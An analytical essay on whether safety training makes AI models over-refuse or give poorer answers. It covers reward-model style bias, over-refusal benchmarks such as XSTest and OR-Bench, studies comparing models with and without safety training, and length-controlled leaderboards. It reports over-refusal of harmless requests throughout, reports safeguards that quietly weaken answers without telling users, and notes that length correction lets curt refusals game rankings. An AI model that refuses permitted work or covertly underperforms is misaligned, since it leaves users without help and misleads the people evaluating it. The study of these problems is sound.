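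Good reward models are affected much less by style when judging safety than when judging other subjects. Across all subjects, including maths and code, the Skywork model got only 46.6 percent of the hard comparisons right, which is worse than guessing. An answer that explains how to rob a bank is presumably easier to spot than one wrong step in a proof.

RM-Bench has two other weaknesses as a test of the quality gap. GPT-4o wrote the refusals and an uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful answers, so they may differ in style even when their length and formatting match. The concise versions are also tidy summaries, so they don't test how a reward model judges clumsy writing. Researchers still use RM-Bench to test methods for removing bias, as in *Patterning in Practice* (2026), but a high score does not rule out that a reward model has learned to associate safety with low quality.

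### What a 97 percent safety score leaves out

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) makes the choice harder in a different way, by giving each of its 450 safety prompts one correct refusal and three answers that comply, so random guessing scores 25 percent. The best reward models still score about 97 percent. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest overall score in the original paper and still led the ranking in 2026, scores 96.7 percent on safety. General-purpose models used as judges did somewhat worse, with 89.5 percent for Claude Opus 4 and 88.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though safety filters may have blocked some requests.

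This test does not control for style. For their questions about following precise instructions, Malik and colleagues took all four responses from one model, so that differences in quality would not decide the result. But the safety responses come from a pool of 12 models, some included because they are unsafe. Complying is also wrong in every safety item, so a program that looked for refusal phrases would probably do well, and Model C might get full marks.

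Scores are much lower when the choice is not between refusing and complying. In *RM-OPD* (2026), several small reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict chose correctly in 58 to 72 percent of pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, where the task is usually to pick the less harmful of two unsafe responses. These are not the models at the top of RewardBench 2, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but telling a refusal from a harmful guide is clearly the easier task. *Reward Auditor* (2025) found that nearly all the reward models it examined became less reliable on safety when it perturbed the test items, more so on RewardBench 2 than on RM-Bench.

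### Which biases are cheap to correct

Formatting can affect a reward model's scores even when the words stay the same. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) took responses to ordinary requests and removed one feature at a time, such as bold text, to make 200 pairs for each feature. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text about 90 percent of the time and the version with an affirmative tone 89 percent of the time. The preference for an affirmative tone could matter in safety pairs because harmful answers often open by eagerly agreeing to help.

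Very little data can create such a bias. Zhang and colleagues started with about 72,000 pairs in which no response contained bold text or lists. Adding about 500 biased pairs, or 0.7 percent of the data, raised a reward model's preference for bold text from 57.5 to 88 percent. The same proportion of pairs favouring lists raised its preference for lists from 51 to 77.5 percent. A few hundred safety pairs with formatted refusals might therefore train a reward model to score that formatting higher, although this experiment did not use safety pairs.

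Bharadwaj and colleagues compared models' judgments with people's on five features: length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Across all five, the models' judgments differed from the human majority's in 39.4 percent of pairs. Reward models did worst on jargon and vagueness, where their judgments differed more than half the time. The vagueness result is a concern for safety training because a reward model that scores vague text higher may also reward safe answers for being vague.

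Their remedy is extra training data in which the response with the exaggerated feature is labeled as the worse one. This reduced the models' disagreement with people from 39.4 to 32.5 percent of pairs. It also cut the average difference between the models' and people's rates of choosing the exaggerated response from 20.5 to 10 points. Overall accuracy stayed about the same.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, correct a finished reward model without retraining it. They collect the model's internal vectors for responses with a feature, such as extra length, and for responses without it. The difference between the two averages gives a direction p, scaled to length 1. They then remove that direction from each response's vector h before the model computes a score:

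$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

The corrections reduced biases about length, expressions of uncertainty and the position of the answer. Applying all three lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. The length results show that developers can overcorrect. An older reward model favoured wordy answers. Several recent ones, trained on data meant to remove that preference, penalised wordy answers and sometimes chose a concise wrong answer over a wordy correct one.

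This treatment worked poorly on two biases. One is sycophancy, here meaning a preference for answers that agree with the user. Removing its direction also made the reward models less likely to agree with users who were right. The other is a preference for the writing style of particular language models. The correlation between a response's score and how typical it was of a given model was weak on average, at about 0.1, but for some models it reached 0.2 to 0.4, either positive or negative.

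The second bias is probably more serious for safety pairs, because different models often write the safe and harmful responses. Fein and colleagues' correction is not designed to remove such a complex pattern. They also tested most of these biases on maths and factual questions, and nobody has shown that the simple corrections work on refusals.

### Can a head labelled "safety" be trusted?

Some reward models score safety separately from other qualities, so a developer could in principle read the safety score alone and ignore style. ArmoRM, an open model with 8 billion parameters, has 19 "heads" that each score one quality, such as safety, honesty or helpfulness. A small network then weights the scores according to the request and adds them up. However, Zhang and colleagues found that ArmoRM's overall score favoured bold text in 98 percent of pairs.

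An informal audit tested each head on 800 natural preference pairs from HH-RLHF. Only the readability head met the pass mark, which was to score the preferred response higher in at least 65 percent of pairs. Two other heads reached about 60 percent. Guessing would rarely exceed 54 percent on 800 pairs, so the audit is too harsh in saying that only one of the 19 heads did better than chance. The safety head, however, did so in only 52 percent of pairs, which is no better than guessing.

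The errors may come more from the data than from the head. Kumar and colleagues count both responses as safe in most of the single-turn pairs, so even a perfect safety score could not predict the label for those pairs. On pairs designed to test refusals, the same head was right 87 percent of the time for dangerous requests and 95 percent for offensive ones.

The audit also found a more worrying result in 200 ordinary pairs whose human ratings differed clearly on helpfulness and by at most one point on four other qualities. The safety head scored the more helpful response higher in 71 percent of them. It therefore seems to measure general quality as well as safety, and might give a guide to spying a higher score for being fluent and helpful. Before using such a head to score safety, a developer should run the four-version test on that head alone and check that the two refusals score about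 the same.

### Combinations that remain untested

Most of these experiments change one phrase, or only the length and format. *Know Thy Judge* rewrites whole responses, but from one competent style into another. No experiment compares a badly written refusal with an expertly written harmful guide while keeping the content of each fixed as the style changes. The strongest form of the "fluency excuses harm" claim is therefore untested, although RM-Bench's test of the Arena-trained model comes close.

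There is even less evidence on "safety means low quality", because the main benchmarks don't test whether a reward model prefers a good refusal to a bad one. This would be easy to fix. The test needs only pairs of refusals with the same content, plus pairs of safe answers to harmless questions that sound risky, so it requires no harmful text.

It is also unclear how much of a reward model's bias reaches the chatbot. Malik and colleagues found that scores on their benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with results when a reward model picked the best of 16 finished answers. The scores predicted the results of reinforcement learning poorly, especially when the reward model and the chatbot came from different model families. Liu and colleagues found that, in ordinary chat, reward models less affected by style produced chatbots with less style bias, but they compared only four reward models.

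## Checking the trained model for over-refusal and poorer answers

A reward model's bias may shrink or grow before it reaches the chatbot, so a developer also has to test the chatbot for both over-refusal and poor answers. Suppose a woman asks how to find out whether someone has put a monitoring app on her phone. The request is harmless, but it shares many words with a request to install such an app. The chatbot might refuse, which is over-refusal, or it might give a poor answer, such as that phone security is complicated and she should see a professional. The hypothesis that "safety means low quality" predicts such poor answers, but the standard tests count only refusals.

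### What XSTest and OR-Bench count

XSTest has 250 safe, handwritten prompts, which experts checked. Each resembles a dangerous prompt. Some use a word with two meanings, as in "How do I kill a Python process?", while others use violent figures of speech or ask about a harmless target. The benchmark also includes similar prompts that are unsafe, to catch a model that answers everything.

OR-Bench is much larger and was built mostly by automated methods. The language model Mixtral 8x7B generated the benchmark's 80,000 prompts from toxic seed words, and several other models checked that the prompts were harmless. The prompts cover 10 categories, such as privacy, violence and deception. A hard subset contains 1,319 prompts that are still difficult for strong models.

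It is debatable whether a model should answer some of the hard prompts. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) gives the example of a prompt about which homemade explosives people used in past conflicts and how they made them. Llama-3.3-70B refused to answer. OR-Bench counts this as a mistake, but some safety policies would require the refusal.

Researchers usually score both benchmarks by searching responses for refusal phrases or by asking an LLM judge whether the model refused. Yoon and colleagues instructed their judge to count any attempt at a reply as an answer, "regardless of how accurate or relevant the response is", so the useless reply to the woman would count as a success.

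Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, give an example of what this leaves out. They gave Qwen2.5-7B ordinary safety fine-tuning and then compared three ways to reduce over-refusal. SCANS and Surgical change the model's internal activations as it writes. DCR, their own method, adds a training stage before the safety fine-tuning. The last column shows how often GPT-4o-mini preferred each model's responses to ordinary instructions over those from the model with only safety fine-tuning.

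| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | XSTest answered | OR-Bench answered | Safe on harmful requests | Answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety fine-tuning alone | 66% | 34% | 95% | 50.0% |
| With SCANS | 84% | 50% | 94% | 45.5% |
| With Surgical | 93% | 71% | 93% | 35.7% |
| With DCR | 93% | 71% | 94% | 45.8% |

Surgical and DCR look identical on both over-refusal benchmarks and nearly identical on safety, but Surgical's answers had a win rate 10 points lower. All three methods made ordinary answers worse while reducing refusals, so a developer who tracked only refusals would have counted each method as an improvement.

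The XSTest scores also need some caution, because DCR trained on the same 250 prompts. Its OR-Bench score is better evidence that the improvement carries over to new prompts.

### Refusal rates in 2026

Anthropic reports that its leading models now seldom refuse harmless requests on most sensitive topics. The June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which describes Anthropic's safety tests, reports "very low rates of over-refusal" on prompts about Anthropic's usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. The *System Card* (2026) for the September models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, also says that the model rarely over-refused. In child-safety tests earlier in the year, Claude Mythos Preview refused 0.04 percent of harmless requests, compared with 0.67 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

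Models can still over-refuse where harmless and dangerous work overlap. Anthropic found that, on cybersecurity tasks in its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. Some leading models also refused most of Weidener and colleagues' requests about ordinary human proteins.

A model's over-refusal rate therefore means little without the topic and difficulty of the prompts. Easy prompts are also a poor way to compare training methods. If two models each refuse four harmless requests in 10,000, a test with a few hundred prompts will probably find no refusals from either.

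### Causes in the prompts

When over-refusal does appear, curt or clumsy refusals in the training data are only one possible cause. Lu and colleagues trace it to the similarity between harmful and harmless prompts. Training a model to give response y to prompt x also changes the probability of y for another prompt x′. In simplified form, they write:

$$\Delta P(y \mid x') \propto K(x', x)$$

K measures how much the gradients for prompts x and x′ overlap, where a gradient is the direction in which a training example pushes the model's weights. If K is high, teaching the model to refuse x also teaches it to refuse x′, even if x′ never appears in the training data.

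Three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters were fine-tuned on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probability of refusal was tracked during training for three prompts, which asked about terminating people the user doesn't like, eliminating jobs at a company, and how hurricanes form. The probability rose for all three, reaching about 10 percent for the hurricane question in the early and middle stages.

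The researchers also estimated K for 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless prompts that sound harmful and 25 ordinary prompts. The overlap between the first two groups was high from the start and hardly changed during training, so ordinary safety fine-tuning did not teach the model to separate them.

DCR is both a remedy and a test of this explanation. Before safety fine-tuning, it trains the model to represent harmful and harmless-but-alarming prompts differently. This reduced K between the two groups, and the same fine-tuning then caused less over-refusal. On OR-Bench, the answer rate rose from 72 to 83 percent for Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 34 to 71 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 59 to 85 percent for Llama-3-8B. Adding XSTest's harmless prompts to the fine-tuning data instead raised the answer rate only for Qwen2.5-7B, to 53 percent, so access to those prompts does not explain most of the gain.

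*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examines the wording of the harmful prompts. One example asks for help creating a fake testimonial video. Only the deception is harmful, but the prompt the model learns to refuse also contains "Can you help me" and "create a video". These harmless phrases can become "refusal triggers".

GPT-4o extracted the triggers by removing the harmful intent from each training prompt and keeping everything else. A request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to open one legally and securely. GPT-4o then rewrote each trigger in three steps, moving further from the original each time. By the last step, the prompt no longer mentioned the filing cabinet and was only about how to obtain documents safely from an office.

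An uncensored version of Llama 3 refused 4 percent of the triggers before safety training. After training that put most of the weight on ordinary instructions, it refused 71 percent of the triggers but only 45 percent of the rewrites most distant from them. After training on harmful prompts alone, it refused 100 percent of the triggers and 96 percent of those rewrites, so distance from the triggers barely reduced refusals.

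The remedy is to add the triggers to the training data, paired with helpful answers. The table compares 248 such examples with about 22,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Koala contains general requests, and GSM8K contains school maths problems.

| Training of uncensored Llama 3 | Koala refused | GSM8K refused | OR-Bench hard refused | Harmful SorryBench requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
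| No safety training | 5.0% | 0.0% | 16.8% | 85.7% |
| Refusals plus Alpaca | 57.2% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 1.4% |
| Refusals plus 248 triggers | 21.1% | 1.0% | 59.2% | 8.0% |

The model trained on the matched examples did far better on over-refusal but was somewhat less safe. Its refusals stayed above the starting level on every benchmark in this experiment, although Xue and colleagues write that their method brings refusals below that level. The model still refused 59 percent of OR-Bench's hard prompts, which is a serious fault.

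The Alpaca result is also suspiciously bad. The model here refused 99.9 percent of 1,319 school maths problems, even after training on 22,000 ordinary answers. Lu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on a similar mixture, and it refused 41 percent of what appear to be the same problems. The training setup here may have been unusual, so the advantage of the matched examples could be smaller elsewhere. However, the advantage also appeared with two other models and two other training methods.

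Over-refusal changed greatly in both studies although the refusals in the training data stayed the same, so a developer who finds over-refusal can't conclude that a quality gap caused it. Testing that requires keeping the prompts fixed and changing the refusals, as Kim and Kim did when they removed the stock refusal statement.

The responses, and not only the prompts, seem to affect how similar the gradients of different training examples are. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, measured this similarity as the share of the gradients' total squared size that lies in the ten strongest directions. A high share means that the examples push the model the same way. The share was 78 percent for harmful prompts with refusals and 29 percent for harmless prompts with helpful answers. It rose to 57 percent when the same harmless prompts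 were paired with the refusals instead.

So the similarity of the refusals explains part of the effect, and the harmful prompts add to it. The proposed explanation is that updates from harmful examples accumulate in a few directions and carry over to similar harmless prompts. The evidence for this carryover is moderate. In the tests, 70 to 84 percent of the harmless prompts met a mathematical condition that guarantees it, but the predicted and actual changes had correlations of only 0.24 to 0.37. More varied refusals might reduce the carryover, but the experiment did not test them.

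### When an answer replaces a refusal

Chen and colleagues also checked the quality of the answers that replace refusals. Their method, GOAL, takes the updates from harmless prompts that sound alarming and removes the part that lies in the refusal directions. It also trains the model to represent harmful and harmless prompts differently, much as DCR does.

Three annotators read responses to 200 such prompts from three versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat, without knowing which version wrote them. One version was trained with ordinary fine-tuning, one with an existing method called ACTOR, and one with GOAL. A response counted as useful if it did not refuse and scored at least 4 out of 5 for both helpfulness and correctness. Subtracting the share of useful responses from the share that did not refuse gives the share that did not refuse but were not useful.

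| Training | Refused | Answered, not useful | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 21.5% | 12.0% | 66.5% |
| ACTOR | 15.0% | 15.0% | 70.0% |
| GOAL | 10.0% | 14.0% | 76.0% |

GOAL produced 23 fewer refusals and 19 more useful answers than ordinary fine-tuning, so most of the new answers were useful. But the refusal rate leaves out answers that didn't give users what they needed. It was 10 percent, while about one in seven of all responses was an answer that fell short.

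GOAL's average helpfulness score was also higher, at 4.12 compared with 3.76. Chen and colleagues take this as an improvement in response quality, but fewer refusals could raise the average even if the answers were no better. If every refusal scored 1, the remaining responses would average about 4.5 under both methods. About 84 percent of answers were useful under both methods, too. GOAL seems to have made the model answer more often, at about the same standard as before.

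This is reassuring about GOAL, but it cannot show whether safety training had already lowered that standard. All three versions started from a chatbot with safety training, so the comparison includes no model without it.

### Comparing models with and without safety training

Yoon and colleagues come closest to making that comparison. They compared four open models, with 27 to 72 billion parameters, to "unaligned" copies of the same models. They made each copy by finding the direction in the model's activations associated with refusing and removing it from the weights. This method requires no new training data, which could itself have changed the quality of the answers.

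Both versions answered 100 prompts from each of XSTest, OR-Bench and OR-Bench's hard subset, in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. GPT-5-mini then chose the more helpful answer, judging every pair in both orders. It was instructed to ignore writing style, so the results mostly reflect content. In a check of about 100 pairs in each of three languages, GPT-5-mini and a native speaker agreed on the better answer 88 to 93 percent of the time when both picked a winner.

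The researchers call the unaligned copy's win rate the "Safety Cost". The name can mislead, because a rate below 50 percent means the judge preferred the model with safety training. The table shows averages across the three benchmarks. For the last column, Yoon and colleagues kept only pairs in which neither answer was more than about 1.5 times as long as the other.

| Model | Unaligned copy's win rate, English | Other languages | Difference, points | Difference at similar length |
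|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 17.5% | 36.8% | +19.3 | +13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28.4% | 39.3% | +10.9 | +8.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.1% | 50.7% | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 57.4% | 47.1% | −10.3 | −5.9 |

The paper concludes that safety training consistently has a greater downside for people who use other languages than for English speakers. That holds for Gemma and Qwen2.5, but Llama shows almost no difference and Qwen3 shows the reverse. Even for Gemma and Qwen2.5, the judge usually preferred the safety-trained model in every language group.

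Removing the refusal direction may have damaged the copies in other ways, which would make safety training look better than it is. On ordinary multilingual tests, Gemma's average score fell from 66.0 to 62.2 and Qwen3's from 69.2 to 65.5, while the other two models lost less than a point. The removal was also incomplete for Llama, whose copy gave unsafe responses to 30 percent of harmful English prompts, compared with 84 percent for Gemma's. The two versions of Llama may therefore have been too alike to show a difference. The differences between languages are more trustworthy than the win rates, because the damage was similar across languages.

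Refusals explain only some of those differences. On OR-Bench's hard prompts, Gemma refused 22 percent in English and 53 percent in Vietnamese, while its unaligned copy refused none. The copy's win rate rose by almost the same amount, from 24 to 54 percent. On XSTest, Gemma refused 15 percent of prompts in English and 11 percent in Korean, and the copy refused at most 1 percent. If refusals were the only cause, the copy's win rate would have been slightly lower in Korean than in English, but it rose from 21 to 38 percent. Gemma's Korean answers must have been worse relative to the copy's in some other way.

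The loss in quality can be small and easy to miss. For example, when asked how to test security cameras, Qwen2.5 gave ten sensible steps, while its unaligned copy gave fourteen, adding checks on camera movement, connected alarms and record-keeping. The judge slightly preferred the longer list. Counting refusals would not reveal this difference, and many readers would be happy with either answer.

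When neither version refused, a second judge model sorted the reasons for each preference into categories. The most common reasons were that the preferred answer was more practical or more comprehensive. Yoon and colleagues infer that safety training suppresses detail. However, some of the reasons seem to come from cases in which the safety-trained answer was preferred, so they are better evidence of what the judge preferred than of what safety training removed.

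As a control, the researchers compared the models on 300 ordinary instructions that don't sound risky. Gemma's gap between English and the other languages fell from 19.3 to 6.2 points, and Qwen2.5's fell from 10.9 to about zero. The loss is therefore mostly limited to prompts that sound risky, as we would expect if the models had learned to write differently about those topics.

The researchers also trained two models from Qwen3-8B-Base without removing any refusal direction. They trained each model on 80,000 examples together, including the same 60,000 multilingual instructions. The other 20,000 were more instructions of the same kind for one model, and English safety examples based on the Olmo 3 recipe for the other. In English, the model without safety data won 57.9 percent of comparisons, so safety training made the answers less helpful. In Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai, it won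 only 39.5 to 43.8 percent, averaging 41.6.

The English result is the most direct evidence so far that safety training can make answers to harmless requests worse. But it counts refusals together with poorer answers, so we don't know how much of the effect comes from quality. Yoon and colleagues think the safety behaviour did not activate in the other languages, but then the win rate there should be near 50 percent, not 42. The safety-trained model gave better answers in those languages even though it had seen fewer examples in them. Perhaps the responses in the safety data were better written than those in the instruction data they replaced. If so, the experiment changed the quality of the training data along with its safety content.

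Neither experiment varied the quality gap. The released models went through many kinds of training, and the two new ones learned from single responses, not preference pairs. The results support one part of "safety means low quality", that safety training can make a model's answers less helpful on risky-sounding topics, but they don't show that curt refusals in preference pairs are the reason. A direct test would train two models on the same preference pairs, except that the refusals would be curt for one model and considerate for the other, and then compare their answers only on harmless requests that neither refused.

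### Does caution spread to a model's character?

Anthropic's constitution treats excessive caution as a real problem. It favours teaching judgement over narrow rules, partly because training on a rule may change how the model sees itself. On this view, a model trained always to recommend professional help may become self-protective in general, and so give the woman with the phone a poor answer.

Lu and colleagues' results suggest a simpler way for caution to spread. If two prompts produce overlapping gradients, a refusal learned on one carries over to the other, regardless of how the model views itself. This effect should weaken as prompts become less like the training examples, as it did with Xue and colleagues' rewritten triggers. A change in the model's character should also affect its responses to prompts unlike any training example, such as requests for feedback on a poem or advice about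 a job offer.

The evidence is indirect and mixed. The model became more likely to refuse the hurricane question, which shows that caution can spread to an unrelated topic, at least for part of training. In the Suan experiments, DPO on safety pairs also lowered answer quality on ordinary instructions. But most of the loss that Yoon and colleagues measured in some languages disappeared on ordinary prompts. That control compared languages with one another, so it would not detect a loss that was equal in all of them.

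None of these experiments measured whose interests the model's answers serve, which is what the claim is about. To test it, a developer could train two copies of a model on the same harmful requests. One copy would learn refusals that protect the assistant ("I could get into trouble for this"), and the other would learn refusals of equal length and fluency that express concern for the people affected. Blind raters would then judge whether each copy's replies to unrelated personal questions are aimed at helping or at avoiding blame. If the two copies differed in this respect, that would be real evidence for the concern described in the constitution.

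### When a weaker model writes the answer

Poor answers can also come from the system around a model. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that sent some requests to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. When Fable 5 returned in July after an export ban, users complained that it had become less intelligent. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that an outside tester found within a day that the weights were unchanged and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus.

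*Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8 percent of tasks in an index of economically useful work from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Most of these were science questions. Artificial Analysis included the fallback answers in Fable's score. Another tester, Vals AI, published one score that included them and a second that counted every refusal as a failure. Vals AI found that Fable refused nearly 100 percent of biology and cybersecurity questions.

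An overall average can hide an effect this concentrated. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 requests, Fable's own answers average 4.5 out of 5 and the weaker model's average 4.0. If 80 requests fall back to the weaker model, the overall score drops only to 4.46. But if 60 of those 80 are among the test's 100 biology questions, the biology score drops to 4.2. It looks as if training made Fable worse at writing about biology, but the drop comes entirely from the weaker model's answers.

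Anthropic's September release allows a cleaner comparison because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards. Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of work in a computer's command line. paddo attributes this to cybersecurity safeguards that interrupted tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Because the weights are the same, the gap cannot come from preference training, so it isn't evidence that such training taught the model that "safety means low quality".

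Developers can also change such a gap quickly, without retraining. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic had cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce false alarms, while still blocking areas such as virology and toxicology. Test results from June may therefore not apply to the product people used in September.

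Some safeguards are harder to see. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes a passage from the June system card about measures that "limit Claude's effectiveness" on requests to help develop frontier language models. Willison (2026) drew attention to the same passage under the headline "If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know". Such measures fit poorly with the constitution's rule that the model should not secretly give a worse answer, even if the company's safeguards weaken the answer and the model does not choose to. A tester may therefore see a deliberately weak answer that contains neither a refusal nor a notice that another model wrote it.

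Safeguards can distort safety tests too. paddo notes that in Anthropic's own attack tests on Fable 5.1, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. Someone testing a deployed chatbot should record which model wrote each response, if the service reveals it, and score the fallback answers separately. A developer with access to the weights can also run the same prompts with the safeguards switched off. If the answers to harmless but risky-sounding questions are still poor, the model itself is the cause.

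## Comparing models while controlling for style and refusals

A developer choosing between finished models often starts with a public ranking, and the best-known rankings measure which answers users or LLM judges prefer. Suppose two chatbots are equally good at ordinary questions, but when a user asks how to secretly read a girlfriend's messages, one replies "I can't help with that" and the other writes a fluent guide. The safer chatbot will rank lower because users tend to vote against refusals. It loses some votes because it withholds the guide, as the developer wants it to, and some because its reply is curt, which the developer could fix.

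Style control is meant to remove the effect of length and formatting from a ranking. It can partly compensate for curtness, but because curt refusals are short, correcting for length also changes how much refusing lowers a model's rank.

### Adding style to the ranking formula

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now Arena, ranks models with the same Bradley-Terry formula that most reward models use, but gives one score, the strength β, to each model instead of each response. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the group that ran the site, adds style to the formula:

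$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big), \qquad z_k = \text{normalize}\left(\frac{f_{k,A} - f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A} + f_{k,B}}\right)$$

Each f is the number of tokens, headers, bold phrases or lists in one answer. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative, so a gap of 20 tokens counts for much less between answers of 500 and 520 tokens than between answers of 20 and 40. Each γ measures how strongly a feature sways votes. A logistic regression estimates every β and γ together from the votes, and the site then ranks the models by β alone.

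| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If normalising gives each feature a standard deviation of 1, then when two models are equally strong, an answer that is one standard deviation longer wins 56 percent of the time. An answer with one standard deviation more lists wins only 51 percent of the time. Formatting looks more important when the regression leaves out length, presumably because heavily formatted answers also tend to be long.

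Controlling for all four features changed many places in the August 2024 ranking:

| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6th to 4th | 2nd to 1st |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16th to 10th | 14th to 7th |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6th to 6th | 4th to 3rd |
| GPT-4o mini | 6th to 11th | 4th to 11th |
| Grok-2 mini | 6th to 18th | 5th to 13th |

A model's rank also depends on which features are controlled for. On all prompts, Claude 3 Opus rose only to 14th when LMSYS controlled for length alone, but to 8th when it controlled for formatting alone. A later post by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added controls for emoji and emotional tone.

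### What a length term does to refusals

In an invented example, models A and B are equally good and usually write 400 tokens. Model A refuses 10 percent of prompts with a single 20-token sentence, and model B never refuses. In 1,000 votes between them, with no ties, A wins half of the 900 in which it answers but only 10 of the 100 in which it refuses, so its overall win rate is 46 percent.

For a refusal, the relative difference in length is (20 − 400)/(20 + 400), or about −0.9. If the standard deviation across all votes is 0.3, this difference is about three standard deviations. With the published length coefficient of 0.249, the formula predicts that a response this short has only a 32 percent chance of winning against an equally strong model. The regression therefore attributes part of A's losses to length, and its estimate of A's win rate at equal length rises to 47.8 percent.

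That result uses a length effect estimated from many models. If the regression were fit to only these 1,000 votes, length would differ only when A refuses, so the length term would absorb the whole penalty.

| Method | A's win rate against B |
|---|---|
| No control | 46.0% |
| Length effect estimated from many models | 47.8% |
| Length effect estimated from these votes alone | 50.0% |

The uncontrolled figure is how often people choose A on the prompts they actually ask. The 50 percent figure measures how good A is when it doesn't refuse. The middle figure is formally A's win rate if its responses were as long as B's. It is harder to interpret because A never writes a 400-token refusal, so the votes provide no evidence about how people would judge one.

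Length control can also weaken the incentive to write good refusals. Suppose another version of A declines the same prompts with considerate refusals of 400 tokens, and voters choose 20 of them instead of 10. Its uncontrolled win rate is 47 percent, one point higher than the curt version's. Because its responses are as long as B's, the correction leaves its win rate unchanged, but it raises the curt version's to 47.8 percent. The curt version now ranks higher, although voters liked its refusals less.

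A similar problem came up a few months before Arena introduced style control. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, corrected an automatic benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. The original benchmark was easy to game. Asking the baseline model itself to be concise or verbose moved its win rate from 22.9 to 64.3 percent. Their formula, in slightly different notation, is:

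$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\big(\tfrac{\Delta}{s}\big) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\, d_x\Big)$$

Here θ is a model's strength, Δ is the difference in length between model m's answer and the baseline b's, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and d is the difficulty of instruction x. The ψ terms let difficulty affect the two models differently. After fitting the formula, the method sets the length term to zero and recalculates the win rate to estimate how often the judge would have preferred model m's answer if both answers had been equally long. With this correction, the baseline model's win rate ranged only from 41.9 to 51.6 percent across the same concise and verbose prompts.

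Each model has its own length effect φ, so short, bad answers can distort it. Dubois and colleagues tested this by cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The uncontrolled win rate was 3.7 percent, but length control raised it to 25.9 percent because the regression attributed the losses to the answers' short length. A penalty on large length effects lowered it to 12.2 percent. A model that refuses in one line whenever it would have answered badly could gain in the same way, even if no one intended it.

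Length control also raised the benchmark's correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking from 0.94 to 0.98. This suggests the judge had been more swayed by length than people are. The higher correlation does not rule out remaining length bias in the benchmark, because Arena voters favour long answers too.

### Taking refusals out of a ranking

LMSYS mentions that the regression could also include words associated with refusal. A yes-or-no term for whether an answer is a refusal would also work. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site added terms in May 2026 to correct for an answer's position on the screen and for whether a model comes from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns. The vote filters in LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* for the second half of 2025 cover repeated prompts, attempts to make a model reveal its identity and anomalous voters, but not refusals.

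Outsiders can calculate their own ranking without refusals. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* says the ranking code is open and the company releases part of its data. LMArena's code package, *Arena-Rank*, includes a worked example of the style-controlled ranking. A developer would first label the refusals, perhaps with a classifier like Pasch's, and then either drop the votes that contain one or add a refusal term to the ranking.

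Dropping the votes on prompts A refused would put A and B level at 50 percent, which hides any over-refusal. It also removes B's answers to those prompts, including harmful ones. A better option is to add a term only for refusals that the safety policy requires. If the policy requires 60 of A's 100 refusals, and voters choose a tenth of both the required and the needless ones, the term removes the effect of the 60 and A's win rate becomes 454 out of 940, or 48.3 percent. A's 40 needless refusals still count against it. But the correction doesn't penalize B for harmful answers, so the comparison still needs a separate safety score.

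### When the longer answer is better

Controlling for length also removes some real helpfulness. LMSYS acknowledges this, giving the example of a reasoning question where a step-by-step explanation makes an answer longer and better. A woman who asks how to find a monitoring app on her phone may get much more help from a page of checks, with advice on what to do if she finds one, than from two sentences. If voters prefer the page for its content, the regression still attributes part of that preference to length.

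Formatting can be useful too. In *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, Caoui (2025) analysed LMArena votes and found that bold text, tables and structured lists add the most value when people want information or practical guidance. In August 2025, LMArena went back to the plain formula for its search ranking because style affected votes differently in search.

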